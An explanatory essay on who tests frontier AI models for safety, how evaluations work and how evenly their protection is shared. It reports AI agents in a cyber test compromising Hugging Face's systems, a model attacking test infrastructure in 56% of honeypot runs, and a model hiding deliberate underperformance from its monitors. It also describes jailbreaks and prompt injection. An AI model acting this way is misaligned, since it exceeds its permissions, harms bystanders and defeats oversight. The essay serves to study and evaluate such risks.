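# Who tests frontier AI models for safety, and how evenly the protection is shared

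## What is a frontier AI safety evaluation, and what can it protect people from?

A frontier AI safety evaluation tests a highly capable AI model to measure what harm it could help cause, how well the protections around it hold, or how it behaves when it acts without close supervision. Developers, the companies that train and usually release these models, run such tests before a launch and use the results to decide what to release, to whom and with which protections. Governments, nonprofits and other private firms also run some.

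A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models have moved further ahead.

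Misuse testing is the part of safety evaluation that checks whether people could get a model to help them do harm, for instance by writing working attack code. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these safeguards, which people outside the company still face. An audit is broader than an evaluation. It independently checks a developer's systems, practices and claims against a standard, using information the public does not have. Sending a thousand prompts to a public chatbot and counting the bad answers is an evaluation, but not an audit.

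How far to trust a result depends partly on who produced it. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the most access to it, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A contractor brings outside skill, but the developer still sets the task and pays for the work. An independent third party chooses its own questions and does not need the developer's money. In practice, contractors and independent third parties can be hard to tell apart, because even a government institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, usually under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The common label "third-party evaluator" covers anyone who is neither the developer nor owned by it, including evaluators the developer pays.

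### Four objects of testing

Tests of **dangerous capability** measure what a model can do at its most helpful. Testers often want a version without refusals, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, lists the main methods. Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics, but they look little like real use. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer. Experts can also probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. They come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but they are too slow to run for every hazard.

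Tests of **safeguards** measure whether someone can get past a model's protections to use a dangerous ability. These protections come in layers, and testers learn more by testing the layers separately. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its November release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the external biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, though earlier models had refused without the filters. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. The full production version had refused all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the gap.

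The **model's own conduct** is a separate risk, because a model can do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Each gives the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

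That incident was also a failure of **company practices**, because someone had to decide how tightly to isolate the test environment. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten isolation and network controls. A model can cause harm even if the public never gets to use it. Scores on released models would not reveal this kind of weakness, which is the main reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, internal use of models and how a company reaches safety decisions.

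### One hazard from test to release: help with cyberattacks

GPT-6 Astra is a useful case to follow from start to finish because OpenAI published so much about it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

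OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the capability tests that followed. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which supplies known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asks for working attacks. But in one task, the model had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different historical flaw that it recalled. So OpenAI staff assembled a new set of flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days.

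Experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They could supervise for safety but could not give hints. After 29 hours, the model broke into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours, and took over the kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, the case for a Critical rating would have been much weaker.

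The next tests covered the safeguards. Without its external filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts built to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to write a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model has the same ability in both cases, so the protection depends largely on knowing who the user is. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added mitigations. Four private red-teaming firms, which attack the safeguards as an adversary would, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

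OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on this and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore set the threshold, weighed the evidence and made the decision. It released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

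Release is only one possible outcome of a safety evaluation. Earlier in the year Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, citing its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In late September OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 because of security concerns, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with the same Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

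OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra after release. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on cyber or biological topics and passes them to a slower model, which blocks high-risk answers. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the system can lose access. This matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps across several sessions, which no single refusal would catch. Another monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI concedes that this monitor may miss some, that harm can occur before it intervenes, and that it cannot automatically pause the conversation on every programming interface.

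### Users and bystanders

Evaluations look for harm to users, such as wrong medical advice or encouragement of suicidal thoughts. They also look for harm to bystanders who may never have opened a chatbot, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker has locked. In the case of Hugging Face, a safety test itself harmed a bystander.

Developers test for the two in different ways. For harm to users, they replay difficult conversations and grade the answers. Some of OpenAI's self-harm tests use conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognize it from the whole exchange. Other tests cover users under 18, in areas such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI first published dedicated tests for this age group with an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. For that update, it ran user-safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most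 people use, and capability tests at the highest. That seems sensible, since an attacker will pay for the strongest setting while a worried teenager will use the default, but the two sets of scores therefore describe the model in different configurations. The user-safety scores also don't show how often people come to harm, because OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases.

A user can switch to another product, but a bystander benefits from a test only if it changes what the developer releases or if its results reach someone who can act. For example, the flaws Astra found in the browser and the kernel went to the software's maintainers, and a fix protects everyone who installs it.

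### What a clean result is worth

A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had the wrong tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The model is old, but the reasoning still applies. OpenAI describes its maximum-effort runs as a way to get an upper bound, but by Barnett and Thiergart's argument they show only the highest level its testers managed to reach.

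Evaluations are also limited by sampling. If a model gives no unsafe answer in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level (because 0.99^300 is about 0.05). At that rate, a million risky conversations would produce 10,000 failures. This bound holds only if real requests resemble the test set, and attackers deliberately write requests that don't. Attackers also retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of cyber jailbreaks, and at that rate ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. This shows why a refusal rate above 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, though it isn't a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and the production filters would stop some of them.

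A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This is evidence that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it tends to do so without instruction. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

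Clean results still have some value. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers do not need to find everything a model could ever do, as long as they are better at finding it than attackers are. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, though they lose that advantage if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers met this bar in 2024. A clean misuse result is therefore best read as a claim about a particular kind of attacker with a particular budget. Tests of the model's own conduct have no attacker to measure testers against, so a clean result there deserves less weight. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

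### Uneven protection as a quantity

Residual risk can differ between groups of people. For one model and one kind of harm, let *p_g* be the chance that a member of group *g* suffers that harm over a year with all safeguards in place, and let *s_g* be its average severity when it happens. Protection is uneven between groups *a* and *b* if *p_a* differs from *p_b* or *s_a* differs from *s_b*. Reporting chance and severity separately is better than multiplying them, because frequent mild harm in one group and rare grave harm in another can give the same product. Protection can also be even but poor, as when a model exposes everyone to the same high risk.

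An overall test score can hide a large gap in safety between groups of users. Suppose a model answers 99% of risky requests safely for nine-tenths of its users, but only 80% for the remaining tenth, who perhaps write in a language its developer hardly tested. Its overall score of 97.1% looks fine, yet the smaller group is twenty times as likely to get an unsafe answer. To find the gap, testers need to use the same requests and grading standard for every group and score each group separately. OpenAI reports separate results for its under-18 tests, but it applies stricter rules in those tests than it does for adults, so the difference between the two scores would mean little.

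The difficulty is greater for bystanders because the test doesn't identify them. A bank with a large security team and a rural clinic with none face the same model and the same refusal rate. They differ in how often attackers target them, how quickly they install fixes and how well they recover, and measuring those differences requires records of real attacks and repairs.

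## Who tests frontier models today?

The companies that build frontier models do most of the testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. (The two are the same model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers.) In-house teams can test snapshots of a model during training, as well as a version that refuses nothing. Outside testers get these only if the developer shares them.

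Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, without the developer's permission. But outsiders need that permission to test a model before release, so the developer largely decides who tests it while the results can still affect the launch.

### Hired help

Some outside testers work for the developer. Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms to compare a model's answers, help evaluate its safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Specialist firms take on harder jobs. Irregular and four red-teaming firms worked on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, also tested the model against prompt injection for OpenAI. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will do something its user never asked for.

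OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. The contract excerpts OpenAI published with it call the assessor a "Supplier", class its work as confidential, and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes anything from that work.

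Academics often come in as individual experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request and asked them to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Academics also supply data for tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics provided 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and reported the score.

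Developers also run bounty programmes, which pay people for each qualifying flaw they report. The developer defines which flaws qualify. These programmes are good at finding holes in safeguards, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### Evaluators that set their own questions

A few specialist organisations design their own tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what models can do autonomously, including how much they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio, in Massachusetts, covers biological risk. Transluce, a nonprofit lab in San Francisco, builds tools for studying how models behave. All four are in the United States or Britain, near the companies they test but far from most of the people who use the models.

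METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept model access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model) from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee would, but METR still depends on developers for what it needs most, early access to their models.

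Some outsiders review developers' documentation without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open and verifiable the reporting is. Nobody needs permission for this kind of review, but a reviewer who has only the card cannot tell whether its numbers are right.

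### Government institutes

The best documented government tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a publicly funded research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated these systems since November 2023. It tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, for effects on individuals and society such as manipulation, for autonomous action, and for weaknesses in safeguards. The institute also argues that a state body can use national-security information about who might attack and how, which private testers lack.

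The AI Security Institute's recent cyber work shows how much a government tester can do when a company cooperates. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had already passed a review. Exercises of this kind usually contain a weakness that the designers planted, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find a way in that the designers did not know about. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot do to a closed model without the developer's help. It published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

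Companies can also refuse to let outsiders test a model, even after allowing tests of another. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that people familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times of concern inside the British government. The institute had previously done cyber testing on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic reported in that model's system card.

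Even an institute with access can run out of time or lack the right version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but the public could not check this claim.

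The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and other companies also let CAISI test models before release, according to Transformer. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it is a regulator as well as a potential tester. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Kenya joined Britain, the United States and the EU in founding an international network of institutes in November 2024, but membership doesn't by itself give an institute access to unreleased models.

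### Who tested which release

The documented outside tests of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models come from a few organisations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an alignment test by the UK institute, included in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Another outside tester, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could do alone. In simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of its own initial findings.

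| Release | Outside testers and what they tested | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | SecureBio: biological risk. UK AI Security Institute: alignment. Sequitur Research: simulated laboratory work. | SecureBio, Mowshowitz, Turner |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | UK AI Security Institute: alignment, and how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Apollo Research: alignment. Irregular: cyberattacks. Gray Swan: prompt injection. Four red-teaming firms: safeguards. | OpenAI |
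| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | METR, among others: automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. | Anthropic, Ticong |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models (METR report of June 2025) | METR, after release and without the companies: autonomous abilities. | METR |

A long list of testers can make coverage look broader than it is, because each tester examines only some of the risks and many examine similar ones. All these tests concern attacks, biology, AI research or the model's own conduct, and none measures whether a model gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager. For harms of that kind, OpenAI runs its own tests and consults advisers, including a network of physicians and a council on well-being. These advisers offer useful expertise on the company's approach, but they don't independently measure the results.

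METR labels each evaluation on its public list "Partnership" or "No company involvement", which makes it easy to see the role of permission. The list has fifteen reports, from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and a joint report on DeepSeek and Qwen models in June.

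Both arrangements have drawbacks. A partner can get a model early, along with information the public lacks, but it works on the developer's terms. Partnership also doesn't always lead to an early warning, as METR's report on GPT-4o came out in August 2024, almost three months after the model did. When METR works alone, it needs nobody's approval to test or publish, but the model is already out, so the test can't delay the release. If the weights are public, the developer also can't recall the copies people have downloaded. An independent test of an open-weight model can still warn users and defenders.

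METR's list has no report on any model from Google, Meta or xAI, even though xAI has given METR access, and none on a Chinese model since June 2025. Outsiders may still have tested these companies' models, since METR is only one evaluator, tests for a narrow set of risks, and publishes only some of its work as model reports. But readers will usually find METR's independent view of a frontier model only if OpenAI or Anthropic made the model.

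### What developers want from outsiders

The industry's fullest statement on the subject is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers. The Forum sees three uses for outside testers.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. If a model falls just short of a danger threshold, an outsider might rerun the tests that produced that result. They might instead review the method, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or just skill at puzzles. Or they might check the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe. Each option misses something. A review of the method won't catch a bug in how staff ran the test, and a review of documents can miss safeguards that don't work as the company designed them.

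In the second use, which the Forum calls robustness, the outsider checks whether the conclusion holds under different methods, either by measuring abilities afresh or by attacking the safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that, as such attacks tend to show, safety training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities within reach. The last use, supplementation, is extra help, such as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company could not have designed alone.

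The Frontier Model Forum treats outside testing as a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it. Under its approach, developers choose the timing and depth of the testing and should give assessors the minimum information necessary. The Forum says a company's own staff could carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the team that did the original one. This makes sense for catching mistakes, since staff who weren't involved in the original assessment will catch many of them, but it is less suited to giving the public a reason to believe the company, because the company still employs the assessors.

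OpenAI's version is similar. It divides outside work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by experts, and its best example is a review. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI had its own staff retrain the model to test whether an attacker could make it highly dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the big labs could run that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing methods and data with outside reviewers and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so others can judge its response. The reviewers improved the test, but they could not check the result by running an experiment of their own.

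### Few testers, young methods

The industry and the evaluators agree that there aren't enough people qualified to test frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as virology with skill at drawing out a model's full abilities.

Careful testing is also slow. In its early days, the AI Security Institute piloted a three-level system to cope with tight deadlines. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including the report. If the results were worrying, experts spent another week or two testing manually. The deepest level, with full red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, could take several weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. An institute that tested both at the deepest level would have had little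 time for other companies' models.

Outsiders often start late as well. Until recently, they often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That is beginning to change. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of work inside the company, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

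The independence of outside evaluators is also disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Such ties could affect which risks an evaluator thinks worth measuring, though they don't make its scores wrong. Evaluators with the same background may also all overlook the same things.

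The methods may be a harder problem than the staffing. Without common technical standards, two assessors can test the same model and produce results that nobody can compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

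## When does one test protect everyone, and when only some people?

Some responses to a safety test protect far more people than others. If a developer keeps a dangerous model off the market, it protects everyone from the risks of that release, including people who have never heard of the company. If it adds a filter that recognises self-harm conversations only in English, people who write in other languages aren't protected. If it gives a powerful security tool to selected companies, those companies can repair their systems first.

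Economists classify benefits like these by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can exclude people. A **public good** isn't used up when people use it, and nobody can be excluded from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A **club good**, such as a satellite network or an academic journal, also isn't used up, but its provider can exclude people.

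An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's owner, but pedestrians had no part in the sale. An AI-assisted cyberattack can likewise harm people who had no part in buying or selling the AI.

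### Who each response protects

Withholding a model comes closest to a public good, though it also withholds the model's benefits. The protection lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but by June it was selling Claude Fable 5, a similarly capable model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software flaws. Withholding therefore gave defenders about two months, and its value depends on what they did in that time.

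Who a filter protects depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A self-harm filter that works in only one language protects people who use that language and leaves speakers of other languages no better or worse off. A cyberattack filter with the same gap protects hardly anyone, because attackers can write their requests in whichever language the filter handles worst. If it worked only in English, even hospitals in English-speaking countries would gain little from it.

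Early access to a defensive tool is a club good. One example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it announced an expansion to around 200 organisations, with partners in over 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026). New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. There is a better reason to exclude people from this club than from a satellite network, because attackers could also use the tool to find flaws, and each new member adds some risk of a leak.

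Fortune (2026) reported that club members could use the model on both their own systems and open-source code. Repairs to open-source code help many people outside the club, while a repair to a bank's private network helps only that bank and its customers.

A government can also decide who gets access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. Anthropic suspended both models for all users (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Some early members, including the security firm Dragos, kept the older preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Later that month the US government cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions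 to use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*).

Access was already uneven before the order. Japanese banks were on the list to test Mythos but European banks were not, according to 杨's Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *特朗普政府持续限制Anthropic最强模型Mythos，海外机构不可访问*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) put the wait at three months. During those months, American export policy partly determined how soon European defenders could use the model to look for flaws.

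### Weakest links and best shots

In the textbook account, the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, so each person is tempted to contribute little and rely on the rest. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other cases. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with a city under attack. The city's safety depends on the lowest stretch of wall if it has one wall of uneven height, and on the highest wall if it has several complete ones.

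Keeping attack tools away from criminals is mostly a weakest-link problem, because a criminal needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, or one stolen copy. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak in one can spread to the rest.

Finding a flaw in a popular browser is a best-shot problem, because only one person has to find it for the maintainers to write a fix. Inventing a better test or training method is also a best-shot problem, as long as others can adopt it. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work often improves a model's abilities too, which gives companies and governments a reason not to share it.

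Many harms to users fit the ordinary sum better. If one developer tests carefully for bad medical advice, its own users benefit whatever its rivals do. Several rules can also apply to a single hazard. For example, one team may find the browser flaw, but each clinic still has to install the fix.

The rule affects how far self-interested developers fall below the level of care that would be best for the group. A few invented numbers illustrate this in Varian's model. Suppose five identical developers would each lose 10 units in a disaster, and each unit of care costs 1. The chance of disaster is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the amount of care that counts under the rule.

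Under best-shot, one developer adds care until another unit would save it less than it costs, and the other four do nothing. The developer stops when 10e^(−*x*) = 1, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. This is too early for the group because the developer ignores the other four's losses. A disaster would cost the five developers 50 units in total, so the best level of care for the group satisfies 50e^(−*x*) = 1, which leaves a 2% chance.

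In the weakest-link case, all five have to raise their care together, so another unit of protection costs 5. The best level for the group satisfies 50e^(−*x*) = 5, which gives 10%. Each developer would choose the same level for itself if it expected the others to match it, so self-interest does no damage here. This agrees with Hirshleifer's result that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding than ordinary public goods, while best-shot goods suffer more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern when people played the games in sequence.

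It would be a mistake to take much comfort from this for AI, for three reasons.

- **Developers differ.** If one of the five would lose only 2 units in a disaster, it stops at 2e^(−*x*) = 1, a 50% chance, and extra care by the other four is wasted. Varian shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it. Each new company near the frontier is another chance of a careless one.
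- **Most of the people at risk are not developers.** Suppose the public would lose another 450 units. The best level of care now satisfies 500e^(−*x*) = 5, a 1% chance of disaster, but the developers still stop at 10%. This gap is the externality.
- **Matching depends on expectations.** If each developer expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is the rational response. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed once players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who preferred to cooperate. AI developers are also unsure where the dangerous thresholds are.

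### Two groups and one test budget

A developer also has to decide which of its users to test for. In an invented example, a model has 90 million users in group A and 10 million in group B. In each group, 0.1% of users make one risky request a month, so group A makes 90,000 and group B makes 10,000. The model responds unsafely to 2% of group A's risky requests and 20% of group B's. The developer's test budget is enough to halve the failure rate in either group, but not both.

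| Choice | Unsafe answers in A | Unsafe answers in B | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new testing | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Spend the budget on A | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Spend the budget on B | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

A developer that wants to minimise total harm picks B, where the budget averts 1,000 unsafe answers instead of 900. If each user in A counts five times as much to the firm, because A's users pay more or are more likely to sue, then testing for A is worth 4,500 to the firm and testing for B 1,000, so it picks A. Any weight above about 1.11 (1,000 divided by 900) is enough to change the choice.

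The firm's overall failure rate would be nearly the same either way, at 2.9% if it picks A and 2.8% if it picks B. But a risky request from B would be 20 times as likely as one from A to get an unsafe answer if the firm picks A, and 5 times as likely if it picks B.

Minimising total harm can also leave people unevenly protected. If B had 8 million users, the budget would prevent only 800 unsafe answers there, and a developer that valued everyone equally would choose A, even though B's failure rate was ten times as high. Someone who objects to that choice is objecting to the goal of minimising total harm, so removing the commercial weights would not satisfy them.

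A weight can have an effect even if nobody at the company writes it down. Askell and colleagues expect firms to under-invest in safety when harm to consumers does not lead to lost revenue, a damaged reputation, fines or successful lawsuits for the firm. In effect, a group's weight is the share of the harm to that group that the firm bears through such losses. For bystanders, who have no subscription to cancel, this share can be close to zero unless the law raises it.

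Varian finds that in the sum and best-shot cases, the court should make whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. That rule fails in the weakest-link case, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to take care. A hospital that could bill an AI developer for every loss, for example, would have less reason to install fixes. In weakest-link cases, the court instead has to set a standard of care for each party and make those who fall below it pay.

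### The case for developer-run testing

The argument so far assumes that a developer cares only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, but they call it a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, since the people who run and work at these companies often care how their products affect others. There is also a good case for developer-run testing that does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

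Whether a test protects everyone depends largely on the tester's expertise and early access. A developer's staff know how they trained the model and can test it during training, when there is still time to change it for everyone. An outside tester who gets access a week before launch may find the same fault when there is only time for a patch.

Security is another reason, and here the weakest-link argument favours the developer. Each outside organisation that holds a version of the model without refusals, or can reach one through an account, gives thieves another place to steal it from. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside auditing, accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential.

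A developer also has its reputation and sales to protect, and missing a flaw can be expensive. By Anthropic's account, the June export order followed reports that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic then went more than two weeks without being able to sell the model. Any company that has been through this has a strong commercial reason to find the next flaw itself.

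Finally, a fix for one group may also protect others. According to people familiar with the matter, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added new classifiers (automatic filters) to Fable 5. The model then returned to users worldwide with the new filters in place. In the invented example, suppose that testing for A uncovers a general weakness, and that fixing it also cuts B's failure rate from 20% to 18%. That prevents another 200 unsafe answers, for a total of 1,100, so testing for A becomes the better choice even for someone who values both groups equally. A cut of just over one percentage point in B's failure rate would be enough.

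I find this argument strongest for flaws in the model itself or in a filter that every request passes through. It is much weaker when the flaw comes from something particular to the group, such as its slang, its local medicines or a language the filter handles badly.

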